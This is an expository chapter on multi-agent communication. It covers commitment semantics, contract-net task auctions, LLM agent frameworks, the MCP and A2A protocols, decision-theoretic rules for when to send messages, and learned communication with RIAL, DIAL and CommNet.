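When the dispatcher awards the job, the commitment becomes unconditional. The robot discharges it by delivering on time and violates it by being late, and the dispatcher may release the robot from it early. Anyone with the message log and a clock can track the commitment without knowing how the robot works. An assertion similarly commits its speaker to its truth, so a false assertion violates that commitment even if the speaker believed it.

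The two accounts can disagree about whether a request has been satisfied. Suppose the dispatcher asks robot-1 to move a pallet, and the robot moves it by accident while clearing an aisle. For Smith and Cohen this does not satisfy the request, because the robot never took on the commitment that the request was meant to produce. On the public account the robot has no further obligation, because the pallet is where it should be.

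Public commitments also have drawbacks. They need a record that both sides accept, which a lossy channel may not provide, and they give a designer little help in deciding when an agent should speak. Definitions based on belief do help with that, and Smith and Cohen present theirs as a specification for designers, not as formulas for agents to manipulate. The belief account is workable for a team built by one laboratory, which can inspect every program and make it sincere. Nobody can do this across companies, so Singh's argument for public commitments is stronger there.

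### Auctioning tasks

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Reid Smith, 1980) uses bids to divide work among agents. A bid is a message whose sender can easily be held to it. An agent with a task to hand out acts as manager in a four-step exchange.

1. Announce. The manager describes the task and says who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. Bid. Each agent that is free and able works out its own terms and sends them.
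3. Award. The manager picks a bid, and the winner becomes the contractor.
4. Report. The contractor sends the result, with progress reports on the way if the task is long.

The roles are temporary. A contractor can split its task, announce the parts and become a manager itself.

Suppose the dispatcher has two jobs, A and B, and three robots that can each take one. Each robot estimates how long each job would take from its own position, which the dispatcher does not need to know.

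| Bid in minutes | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Robot 3 | 12 | 10 |

The dispatcher announces A, receives bids of 4, 5 and 12 minutes from robots 1, 2 and 3, and awards it to robot 1. When it announces B, robot 1 is busy, so robots 2 and 3 bid 11 and 10, and robot 3 wins. The total is 4 + 10 = 14 minutes of robot time. If robot 2 had taken A and robot 1 had taken B, the total would have been 5 + 5 = 10. Giving A to robot 1 saved one minute on A but left only distant robots for B. If the dispatcher had announced B first, the same greedy rule would have found the best assignment.

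The loss has no upper limit. If the bids of robots 2 and 3 for B had been 110 and 100, greedy awards would have totalled 104 minutes and the best assignment would still have totalled 10. If each bid is instead the value of giving a job to a robot, and the manager repeatedly accepts the highest remaining bid, the total value is guaranteed to be at least half of the best possible. This is because each award rules out at most two pairings in the best assignment, the one that uses the same robot and the one that uses the same job, and neither can be worth more than the award.

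The dispatcher can avoid the loss by collecting all the bids before awarding any jobs. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, then finds the assignment with the lowest total in a time that grows roughly as the cube of the number of robots. But the dispatcher has to hold job A until the bids for B are in, which is impractical if B arrives an hour later. Letting the robots trade jobs afterwards does not always help either. Starting from the greedy result here, moving any single job or swapping jobs between any two robots raises the total, and only a change involving all three robots lowers it.

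Suppose robot 3's bid for B is lost. When bidding closes, the dispatcher has only robot 2's bid of 11, so the total rises from 14 to 15. The dispatcher can't tell that a bid was lost, because a robot that is busy or unable to do the job also sends no bid. If every bid is lost, the dispatcher can announce the job again. A lost bid occasionally helps. For example, if robot 1's bid for A had been lost, robot 2 would have won A, robot 1 would have been free for B, and the dispatcher would have reached the best assignment.

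The bidders have a similar problem, since a robot that hears nothing cannot tell whether it lost. FIPA's version of the protocol therefore adds an explicit rejection message, which frees the losing bidders to bid elsewhere. Losing an award message does more damage than losing a bid message, because the dispatcher counts the job as under way while nobody is doing it.

### How language-model frameworks carry messages

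The older languages made it easy to follow who had asked for what, but Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Self-Talk* that those languages' fixed vocabularies and brittle parsers work poorly for open-ended tasks. Language-model agents can read almost any text, so designers of the new frameworks began with plain conversation and then added back some of the structure.

CAMEL, a 2023 paper by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, gives messages between agents very little formal structure. A person supplies an idea and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer building a trading program. One model plays the user and is told only to give instructions, one at a time. The other plays the assistant and is told only to answer with solutions. The opening prompts also tell the user model to send an agreed marker when the task is done. Apart from that marker, only the sender's role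 shows whether a message is an instruction or a solution, and this fails when the models stray from their roles. Li and colleagues saw assistants start giving instructions, or promise to do the work instead of doing it. Some pairs kept thanking each other and saying goodbye without ending the conversation.

AutoGen, which Wu, Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the developer program the conversation between agents. Every agent can send messages, receive them and generate replies, whether it is run by a language model, a person or a piece of code. In a typical pair, an assistant writes code and its partner runs it, automatically replying with the output or the error message. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. In larger groups, a manager agent chooses the next speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it to everyone. The program therefore determines who answers whom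 and when the conversation stops, but the messages can still be free text.

In MetaGPT, by Hong and colleagues (2023), agents take the roles of a software company and exchange documents instead of chatting. A product manager writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into an interface design, a project manager derives a task list, and engineers and testers work from these. Each document has a set format and goes into a shared pool. An agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work only when all of them are available. The system thus enforces the kind of wait in Malone and Crowston's example, where an engineer needs the designer's drawing before starting. The set format guarantees that an interface design has all its sections, but the design can still be wrong.

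Shared files go further in removing the addressee. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov trace such designs to Linda, a 1985 system in which programs left data in a common space for others to pick up, without naming one another. Coding agents often use a repository in the same way. Files stay available, so they are useful to agents that work at different times. But the writer does not learn whether anyone has read a file, and a reader may mistake a rough plan for a decision. Version control detects when two agents edit the same line, but not when they write contradictory assumptions into different files.

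Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a difficulty that Linda programs did not have. A language model's output is sampled from a probability distribution, so an agent that followed an agreed format in every test may still break it in the next run. The receiver can expect the right format most of the time but has to check every message.

### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Agents from different companies may not share a framework, but two open standards now connect most of them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models to tools and data. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent can delegate work to another. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. According to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), A2A moved there on 17 August 2026 and more than 150 organisations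 back it. Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass tasks to the agents inside apps.

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. A client sends a server a structured request, such as a call to a search tool with its arguments, and the server returns a result. The release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the removal of sessions as the main change. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can first request a list of the server's capabilities, but does not have to. If a tool needs confirmation during a call, the server requests it, and the client sends the call again with the answer attached. Long jobs use an optional extension, in which the client periodically checks the job's status.

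An MCP server that has to remember something between calls gives the model a handle, a label that the model passes back in later calls. This is convenient for one agent, but if two agents hold the same handle, MCP does not specify whose call should take effect first, so the tool's designer has to decide. A group of core maintainers decides which changes enter the standard. According to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), they will publish a version every March and September, the next on 30 March 2027.

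A2A is closer to FIPA in what it covers. Its first stable version, 1.0, dates from March 2026. A2A assumes that the other agent's memory, plans and tools are hidden. An agent publishes a card at a fixed web address that lists its skills, how to reach it and how to log in. Version 1.0 also allows signed cards, so a client can verify whose card it is. The client sends a message, and the other agent either answers directly or opens a task. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) lists the states of a task as submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for authorisation, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Results are attached to the task as artifacts, such as documents or data files.

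A client can follow a task by asking repeatedly, by keeping a connection open, or by registering an address to which the agent sends updates. On an open connection, updates must arrive in the order they arose, and every connected client must get the same ones. A client that drops out and reconnects may still miss status messages, so the specification warns against using messages as a "reliable delivery mechanism" for critical information. It requires agents to try at least once to deliver an update to a registered address, but lets them give up after repeated failures, and it warns clients to expect duplicates. Agents may use message identifiers to detect a repeated request but need not, so a client that resends an order after a timeout could end up with two orders. The draft proposal *Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) adds that such protocols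 assume a live connection although many agents sleep, and suggests a standard signal for an agent that is asleep.

The new standards settle the dispatcher's four questions quite differently from FIPA.

| | FIPA | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of act | One of 22 defined acts | A method, such as calling a tool | An operation, such as sending a message; the message itself is marked only "user" or "agent" |
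| Content language | Named in the message | Arguments that fit the tool's schema | Text, files or structured data |
| Vocabulary | Named in the message | The server's tool names and descriptions | The skills on the agent's card, plus optional extensions |
| Expected reply | Set by a named protocol | A result, or a request for input | One message, or a task with fixed states |

### What the protocols leave to the agents

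The Agentic AI Foundation illustrates A2A with a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. It asks several suppliers' agents for price and delivery, picks one and tracks the order as a task. This is a contract net in outline, but A2A supplies only the messages and the tracking, so the restaurant's agent has to compare the offers itself. A2A also has no separate act for a bid or an award. "We need 20 kilos of tomatoes by five" might be an enquiry or an order, and A2A marks both the same way. A language model will usually interpret the message correctly from context. If it mistakes an enquiry for an order, every message is still valid and the task runs normally, even though nobody ordered the delivery. The two sides can agree on an extension that gives such messages typed fields. This makes errors less likely, as FIPA's ontologies did, provided that both sides interpret the fields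 the same way.

A2A's task states are public, so it avoids the problem of unverifiable beliefs. But the supplier decides when a task is "completed", whereas Smith and Cohen's joint task ended only after the requester had accepted the report. A completed A2A task accepts no further messages, so a restaurant that finds the tomatoes unripe has to open a new task that refers to the old one.

Neither standard requires the parties to have the same goals. An agent's card describes what the agent can do but not whose interests it serves. The warehouse robots all worked for the dispatcher, so they had no reason to distort their estimates, but a supplier quoting a price does.

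The protocols also leave conflicts between messages to the receiver. Suppose two of the restaurant's agents have access to the same order, and one raises it to 30 kilos while the other asks to cancel it. A2A fixes the sequence in which the supplier's updates reach the two agents, but it has no rule for which instruction should prevail. Even then, the supplier's agent will only attempt the cancellation. Tambe's helicopter pilots resolved such conflicts with a crude rule that subordinates conform to their leader. The restaurant has to set a similar rule for its agents itself.

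## Deciding when a message is worth sending

A2A gives a supplier's agent a standard way to report a finished order, and joint intentions theory gives it a reason to do so, but neither includes a way to weigh the report's benefit against the drawbacks of sending it. Decision theory treats sending a message as another action, which an agent should take only when the expected benefit to the team outweighs those drawbacks.

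### Where the value of a message comes from

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner laid the groundwork in the early 1970s with *The Economic Theory of Teams*. In their model, team members share one payoff but see different things. Each follows a rule that turns what it has seen into a decision, and the problem is to find the set of rules with the highest expected payoff. A message is worth something only if the information it gives the receiver leads to a better decision.

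The value of a message is how much it raises the expected score. For the two searchers in the four-room building, one bit raised their expected score from 0.5 to 1, so it was worth 0.5. Now suppose both searchers know that casualties are in the left-hand room of either half nine times out of ten. The searcher who sees two empty rooms will try the left-hand room on the other side and be right 90% of the time without a message, so the same bit is worth only 0.1.

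If each message lowers the score by 0.2, a team that always sends one scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is worse than the 0.9 it would get by staying silent. The team does best if the searcher who sees the casualty sends a message only when the casualty is in the right-hand room. It then always succeeds and sends a message one time in ten, so it scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. This works because the listener can take silence to mean "left", provided that both know the rule and no message goes missing.

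### The COM-MTDP

Marschak and Radner's basic problem has a single round of decisions. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, extended it to many steps and added explicit messages. Their model, the COM-MTDP, has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and observations as the Dec-POMDP. It adds or changes three parts:

- Σ, the set of messages that each agent can send;
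- B, the set of belief states an agent can be in, where a belief state is the agent's full record of its own observations and of all messages so far;
- the team's reward, R = R_A + R_Σ, where R_A scores the state and the actions, and R_Σ is the cost of the messages, which is zero or negative.

Each time step has a talking phase followed by an acting phase.

1. Each agent observes something and adds it to its record.
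2. Each agent chooses a message, or silence, on the basis of that record.
3. The messages arrive, and every agent adds them to its record.
4. Each agent chooses an action on the basis of the longer record, the team receives its reward, and the world moves to its next state.

An agent needs two policies, one for sending messages and one for acting. Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and correctly, and that all the agents know this, so a message becomes common knowledge as soon as an agent sends it. Halpern and Moses proved that messages cannot create common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. The assumption makes the model easier to analyse, but every result below depends on it.

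### Free messages

Pynadath and Tambe prove that when messages carry no penalty and agents can send everything they observe, no team can do better than one whose members always report all their observations truthfully and act on them as well as possible.

This is because a team whose members report everything can copy any team whose members stay silent, drop hints or lie according to some set of rules. Each member of the reporting team has all the observations and knows the other team's rules, so it can work out which messages the other team's members would have sent and what its own counterpart would have known after receiving them. If each member takes the action its counterpart would have taken, the reporting team behaves exactly like the other team and gets the same average score. This works for any other team, including the best one, so reporting everything is always at least as good.

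Searchers with the same interests can't gain by lying to each other, since lying helps the liar only when interests differ. Suppose one searcher always says "left" for right and "right" for left. A partner who knows this can reverse the words and learn as much as it would from a true message, while one who doesn't know goes to the wrong room, which helps neither searcher.

The proof also assumes that agents remember everything and that reasoning takes no time or effort, so it does not show that people or language-model agents should read everything their colleagues write.

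### How free messages simplify planning

Free messages also make the best plan easier to find. After each communication phase, all the agents hold the same record, so none has a private history. The team is then equivalent to a single agent that receives every observation and chooses every action, and the designer needs only one policy.

Planning for a single agent that sees only part of the world is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may need exponential time. If the team's combined observations always reveal the exact state, the task is easier still, because it becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, solvable in polynomial time. Pynadath and Tambe summarise the worst cases in a table, with classes ranging from P, the easiest, through NP and PSPACE to NEXP.

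| | Each agent sees the whole state | The agents' observations together reveal the state | Even together, they may not reveal it | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Messages at a cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

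A cost on messages removes the advantage, because the cost may be so high that the team does best by never sending any. Planning with costly messages therefore includes planning without messages as a special case and is at least as hard. This is why Goldman and Zilberstein found that costly communication left worst-case complexity unchanged. Messages make no difference in the first and last columns, because the agents have nothing to tell one another.

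The table shows how hard it is to find the best plan, not how good that plan is. Removing all of a team's sensors moves its problem from NEXP to NP, but the team will do worse. Even a problem in P may be impractical to solve, since the number of states can be very large.

### STEAM's rule

Because the full problem is so hard, many systems have experts write the plans for action and let the agents decide only about messages. STEAM, the teamwork program for simulated helicopter pilots, works this way. Tambe's rule for a pilot who learns that a joint activity is over uses four quantities:

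- B, the benefit to the team if everyone ends the activity together;
- τ, the probability that some teammates do not know it is over;
- C_mt, the cost if the team then ends it in a miscoordinated way;
- C_c, the cost of sending the message.

If the pilot sends the message, the team can expect B − C_c. If the pilot stays silent, it can expect (1 − τ)B + τ(B − C_mt), which simplifies to B − τC_mt. The pilot should therefore send the message when

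τ × C_mt > C_c.

The following numbers are only illustrations, since STEAM itself rates each quantity as low, medium or high.

| Situation | τ | C_mt | τ × C_mt | C_c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a waypoint in clear weather | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Stay silent |
| Reached a waypoint in fog | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Send |
| Reached a waypoint in fog, enemy listening | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Stay silent |
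| Enemy tanks ahead in clear weather | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | Send |

To estimate τ, a pilot assumes that teammates flying alongside can see what it sees. They probably see the tanks too, but missing them would be so costly that the pilot reports them anyway. The designer supplies the costs and information about who can hear which radio channel.

STEAM uses a similar rule at the start of an activity. The pilots skip the request-and-confirm exchange if the expected loss from starting without a joint commitment is smaller than the cost of the messages. If the whole team has just finished one activity and only one other can follow, each pilot assumes the others will go on to it. Pilots may disagree about this, and one may start while the others wait for a request, so STEAM includes routines to recover from the error.

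A pilot may also be unsure whether what it has seen should end the activity. Let δ be the probability that it should, and C_n the cost of a false alarm. The pilot should send the message if δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n. Suppose the pilot sees a distant vehicle, and δ = 0.2, τ = 0.5, C_mt = 40, C_c = 1 and C_n = 10. The left side is 4 and the right side is 9, so the pilot should not tell everyone to abandon the route. STEAM also has a weaker message, which only warns of a threat to the activity. It has no false-alarm cost but brings a smaller benefit. If the benefit is smaller by 1, the total cost of the warning is 2, including C_c. This is less than the expected loss of 4 from silence, so the pilot sends the warning.

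### Cautious, balanced and reckless teams

Tambe compared STEAM's normal pilots, the "balanced" team, with a cautious team that always sent its messages and a reckless team that sent them only when the penalty for miscoordination was very high. In one set of tests, four pilots flew the attack mission under six conditions, and the balanced team completed it in all six. That team sent fewer messages when a shared radio channel let everyone hear the commander's instructions, or when the penalty for sending messages was higher. It sent more in poor visibility, when pilots could no longer assume that the others had noticed a waypoint.

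The cautious team also always completed the mission, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With all the pilots on one workstation, its simulation could not keep up in real time with more than six agents in the attack mission or seven in the transport mission. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions, because its rule kept the pilots from sending a message whose absence would do only moderate harm, although the others were unlikely to know its content. On the shared channel the reckless team reached the battle position, but other missing messages left some of its members stranded there.

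In the transport mission, the reckless team at first succeeded with only one or two messages, fewer than the balanced team used. Tambe takes this as a sign that the balanced team could be more selective. But when the transports arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team performed badly and the balanced team coped. These tests are good evidence against both extremes in this simulator. They measure message counts and mission success but don't compare them with an optimal policy, so they don't show how close STEAM's rule comes to the best possible one.

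### What a single cost misses

STEAM can assign a different cost to each joint goal, but within a mission the cost of miscoordination stays the same wherever the teammate is. In many tasks, the cost depends on how much of the job is left. Suppose a transport helicopter has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows that an enemy radar is gone. With d units of the route left, it needs 2d steps at low altitude or d at normal altitude. A message that the radar is gone therefore saves d steps.

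If each step saved is worth 0.1 and the transport has a 50% chance of not noticing on its own, the expected saving from a message is 0.5 × 0.1 × d.

| Distance left | Expected saving | Net gain if a message costs 0.25 | Net gain if a message costs 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.45 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 6 | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

A designer choosing a single cost of miscoordination might use the value for the middle distance, 0.6, which gives an expected saving of 0.30 at every distance. If a message costs 0.25, the sender always sends it and loses 0.10 whenever the transport is 3 units away. If a message costs 0.35, the sender never sends it and misses a gain of 0.10 whenever the transport is 9 units away. When a message costs 0.35, no single cost of miscoordination can produce the right decision at both distances, because the sender should send the message at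 9 units but not at 3.

### Two helicopters and a radar

Pynadath and Tambe tested the rule on a mission of this kind. A transport helicopter and an armed escort helicopter fly along a line of ten steps. A radar is at one of eight positions, and neither helicopter knows which in advance. The escort destroys the radar when it reaches it, and can then send one message, "clear". The transport may notice for itself that the radar has been destroyed, but this is less likely the farther it is from the radar. Each helicopter earns a reward for every step it spends at the destination.

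The researchers varied two settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 121 versions of the mission. The settings were how easily the transport notices that the radar has been destroyed (observability) and how much the message costs. They compared other policies with a "locally optimal" one. Under this policy, when the escort learns that the radar has been destroyed, it compares the expected reward of sending the message then with that of never sending it, taking into account every past that fits what it knows and every possible future. The table shows how much the other policies lost compared with this one.

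| Escort's policy | Mean loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always telling and never telling lose almost the same amount on average. Always telling does worst when the penalty for sending a message is high and the transport can see for itself, while never telling does worst when the penalty is low and the transport cannot see. STEAM usually follows whichever of the two is better, which cuts the mean loss by roughly half or more. It loses most near the thresholds where it switches between them, because in any one version of the mission it either always sends the message or never does. The locally optimal escort changes more gradually, and when the penalty is high it still sends a message if the transport has far to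 go.

In many versions of the mission, the locally optimal escort sends fewer than one message on average, so the team sometimes never reaches mutual belief that the radar is gone. Joint intentions theory commits the team to reaching that belief, but Pynadath and Tambe show that doing so can lower the team's score. They also found that STEAM tends to send too many messages when messages carry a high penalty and observability is low. An earlier report had treated one case of this in a realistic mission as an exception.

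An exhaustive search found a better policy than the locally optimal one. When observability is high, the escort waits one more time step after destroying the radar and watches how far the transport moves. If the transport has sped up, it must have noticed that the radar is gone, and no message is needed. If it is still flying slowly, the escort sends the message. The search found this strategy using only the model, without the inference being programmed in. The improvement was small, 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most. The search took more than 150 minutes, while the locally optimal policy took less than 5 seconds to compute.

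For this mission, the locally optimal policy clearly offers the best trade-off between performance and computing time. But its computing time grows exponentially with the number of time steps, while STEAM's rule takes the same short time for a mission of any length. The experiment also covers only one possible message, from one sender, over a perfect channel. Pynadath and Tambe expect the ranking of the policies to hold when agents face many such decisions, but they did not test this.

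### Choosing the moment to talk

Some teams work apart for long periods and must decide when to update one another. Goldman and Zilberstein study pairs of agents whose observations together reveal the state, and who exchange observations whenever either starts a conversation. Each exchange carries a single penalty. If the penalty is the same for every message, the agents can do no better than to send their latest observations, because a shorter message would not reduce the penalty and a longer one would add nothing. This result no longer holds if longer messages carry larger penalties, since a robot might then do better to send only one of its two coordinates.

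*Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) studies when agents should communicate. In one example, two robots on a 10-by-10 grid have to meet as soon as possible. Each knows only its own position, and each attempted move succeeds with a fixed probability. They start by heading for a point halfway between them. If one falls behind because its moves fail, they can exchange positions and choose a new halfway point.

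The robots use a "myopic-greedy" rule, which picks the best time to talk by assuming that they can talk only once during the whole task. After they talk, they apply the rule again from their new distance, so they may talk several times. For robots 10 squares apart, when each step costs 1, the rule has them talk after the following number of steps.

| Chance that a move succeeds | Message costs 0.1 | Message costs 1 | Message costs 10 |
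|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

When sending a message carries a large penalty, the robots wait to send one until about the time they should have met. For example, a robot with 5 squares to go and a 20% chance of moving at each attempt needs 25 steps on average. If the robots have already met by the time set for the message, they don't need to send it.

When a message cost 0.1, a tenth as much as a step, the rule did almost as well as constant free communication. With moves succeeding 20% of the time, robots that never communicated scored −104.9 on average, robots that used the rule scored −63.8, and robots that communicated constantly for free scored −62.9. Across the four success rates tested, the rule achieved about 97% or more of the gain from free communication. This was an easy test because messages cost so little compared with steps.

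A second method gives each agent its own goal and a period to work on it before the next exchange. Goldman and Zilberstein tested it over ten time steps on two machines, one making boxes and the other the cereal to fill them. When each exchange subtracted 10 from the score and both machines worked 80% of the time, the method scored −81.8, against −111.0 for communicating at every step. But machines that never communicated would have scored at least −20, because their work subtracts at most 20 in total and finished products only add to the score. The method did find a plan with almost no communication, scoring −17.3, when both machines worked only 20% of the time. These results show that the method beats constant communication, but not that it reliably identifies when agents should not communicate.

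The second method also assumes that the agents do not interfere with each other while they are apart. If they do, let Δ be the largest extra cost that one agent's choice of goal can impose on the other. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the plan is then at most 2TΔ worse than the best one, where T is the number of steps. With Δ = 1 and ten steps, the bound is 20, so it is useful only when the agents interfere very little.

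### Now or never

Short-sighted rules simplify the problem by assuming that an agent has only one chance to send a message. In the version that Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein (2005) examined, the agent must send it now or not at all. They found that the assumption leads to poor behaviour in some situations, and got better results by relaxing it.

The escort shows one way this can happen. Suppose that the transport has 9 units to go and a 50% chance of not noticing, that each step saved adds 0.1 to the reward, and that sending a message subtracts 0.3. Sending the message now gains 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.15 compared with silence, so an escort that assumed this was its only chance would send it. If the escort waits one step to see whether the transport speeds up, the message will save only 8 steps, but the escort will have to send it only half the time. Waiting therefore gains 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3)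 = 0.25.

An agent can also undervalue a message. If a door has a two-part code and an agent can send only one part at a time, the first part is worthless by itself, so an agent that judged each message as if it were the last would never start sending the code.

Methods can also go wrong by ignoring or underestimating the cost of messages, which leads agents to communicate too much, as Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) point out in *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability*. In their approach, each agent compares, from its own point of view, the expected reward with and without the message. This takes a lot of computation because the agent has to reason about both the state of the world and what the other agents believe.

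### Recent work on selective messaging

Engineers of wireless networks have come to the same idea. Classical communication theory judges a system by how accurately the receiver can reconstruct what was sent. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that instead judge a message by how much it helps the team reach its goal, which is Marschak and Radner's principle applied to radio links. The survey points out that in many standard designs, agents communicate first and decide afterwards, whether or not the decision depends on the information.

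Two of the measures in the survey are the age of information, or how out of date the receiver's latest update is, and the value of information, or how much an update would improve the outcome. Age is easier to measure but can be misleading, because a parked robot's last reported position is still correct after an hour, while a fast drone's may be useless after a second. Charalambous and colleagues describe a drone control system that used both measures to filter out redundant commands. It sent over 60% less data and still controlled the drone effectively. Redundant commands are the easiest messages to drop, because the drone would do the same thing without them.

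The value of a message also varies from team to team. In Chauhan and Bera's 2026 experiments, the humanoid carriers did not need messages but the ground vehicle did, so a single rule for both teams would be wrong for at least one of them.

All these calculations need estimates of how likely the partner is to know already, how bad a mistake would be, and what each action is likely to lead to. Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that a model providing these estimates may not be available, and suggest learning its parameters from many runs. Agents can also learn when to open or close the channel directly from reward, without first building a model.

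## Learning a communication system from reward

If agents can learn when to send a message, they may also be able to learn what to put in it, which designers usually decide beforehand. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) give the example of robot football, where designers program players to report their position and distance from the ball at every step. In a learned system, the designer supplies only a channel and a reward, and the agents learn through practice what to send and how to respond. This is attractive when nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, or when the channel is too narrow for an ordinary message format.

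### Why a signal is useless at first

Suppose the two searchers in the four-room building have no agreed code. The one who sees the casualty can send a 0 or a 1, and the other then chooses the left or the right room. At first both act at random. If the sender tries 1 for "left", its partner ignores the signal and enters the left room half the time, so the pair earns 0.5 on average. Sending 0 also earns 0.5, so the sender has no reason to prefer either. Its partner has no reason to start using the signal, because 0s and 1s are equally common whichever room the casualty is in. Neither can improve alone, so they have to arrive at matching habits at the same time.

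*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) studies this problem with a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, and he may also declare that every prisoner has now been in the room. All the prisoners go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. They can communicate only through the switch, which holds one bit. With four prisoners and ten days, a single prisoner has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies, too many for random search.

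### Trial and error, or gradients

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of learning a code. One, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats sending a message as another action. Each agent has a neural network that estimates how much reward the team can still expect after each possible action and each possible message. The agent picks the action and message with the highest estimates, except that 5% of the time it picks at random. Training then uses the reward to correct the estimates for the action and message the agent picked. The two searchers were learning in roughly this way, so RIAL still depends on the agents finding a code by chance.

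In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender's network passes a number directly to the receiver's network during training, instead of picking a discrete message. The two networks then work as one, so the training program can trace the receiver's error back through the message and calculate how a slight change in the number would have changed the error. This calculation, called a gradient, is the standard way to train a single neural network.

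Suppose the searchers use DIAL, and the receiver's untrained network happens to predict a slightly higher score for the left room when the incoming number is larger.

1. The casualty is on the left, and the receiver enters the left room expecting 0.5. The team scores 1, so the estimate was too low. A larger number would have raised it, so training shifts the sender towards larger numbers when the casualty is on the left.
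2. The casualty is on the right, and the receiver enters the left room again. The team scores 0, so the estimate was too high. Training shifts the sender towards smaller numbers when the casualty is on the right.
3. The number now carries some information about the room, so the receiver does better by relying on it more, which makes the next corrections to the sender larger.

A small random bias in the receiver's network is therefore enough to start a code. Foerster and colleagues show this with a game that pays +1 or −1 depending on two hidden digits, one seen by each agent, and on the receiver's action. Until a code exists, every message leads to an average reward of 0, so a sender using RIAL has nothing to learn from. In DIAL, the gradients also depend on the receiver's digit and action, so they do not average to zero.

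This leaves a mismatch between training and use. A real number can carry many bits, while the light switch carries one, and agents that relied on fine differences during training would fail with the switch. Foerster and colleagues therefore put a unit between sender and receiver that treats the sender's number m as follows:

- in training, the receiver gets Logistic(m + noise), where the noise is random with standard deviation σ, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
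- in use, the receiver gets 1 if m is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

With σ = 2, the value they used in most tests, the noise has the following effect.

| Sender's number m | What the receiver typically gets in training | What it gets in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.92 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.08 to 0.82 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.998 to 1.000 | 1 |
| −8 | 0.000 to 0.002 | 0 |

Because of noise, the receiver cannot reliably tell 0.5 from −0.5, but it can always tell 8 from −8. Senders therefore learn to use extreme numbers, whereas without noise their numbers clustered in the middle. Rounding the extreme numbers to 0 or 1 afterwards loses almost nothing. At about this noise level, only two values remain reliably distinct, so the channel carries about one bit.

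With three prisoners, both methods found the best policy, and DIAL was faster when all the prisoners used copies of one network. With four, DIAL with a shared network did best, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than prisoners who ignored the switch. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, exchanged one bit per step, and had to name each other's digit at the end. Each agent received four bits before it had to answer, enough to distinguish sixteen patterns. The DIAL agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, while the RIAL agents learned nothing. The games are tiny, but both methods had the same tasks and network design, so the results are good evidence that the training signal matters.

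### Averaging, gating and addressing

Sukhbaatar and colleagues designed a system for larger teams, CommNet, at about the same time. Each agent j has a hidden state hⱼ, a list of numbers that summarises what it has seen. The agents broadcast these states, and each receives the average of the others':

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) × Σ hₖ, summed over every agent k other than j,

where J is the number of agents. Each agent combines cⱼ with its own state to get a new state, and the team usually repeats this once before anyone acts. An average works for any number of senders, so agents can join or leave.

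In one test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different lever out of five, knowing only their own identity numbers. After learning from reward alone, CommNet teams covered 94% of the levers, against 59% for teams without messages. The 59% baseline is weak, because five agents pulling levers at random would cover 1 − (4/5)⁵, or 67%, on average. In a second test, cars that could see only the squares around them had to cross a junction, and a run failed if any two collided. With the best type of network, messages cut failures from 9.4% to 1.6%. On a harder map with four connected junctions and a simpler network, messages cut failures only from 26.9% to 22.5%.

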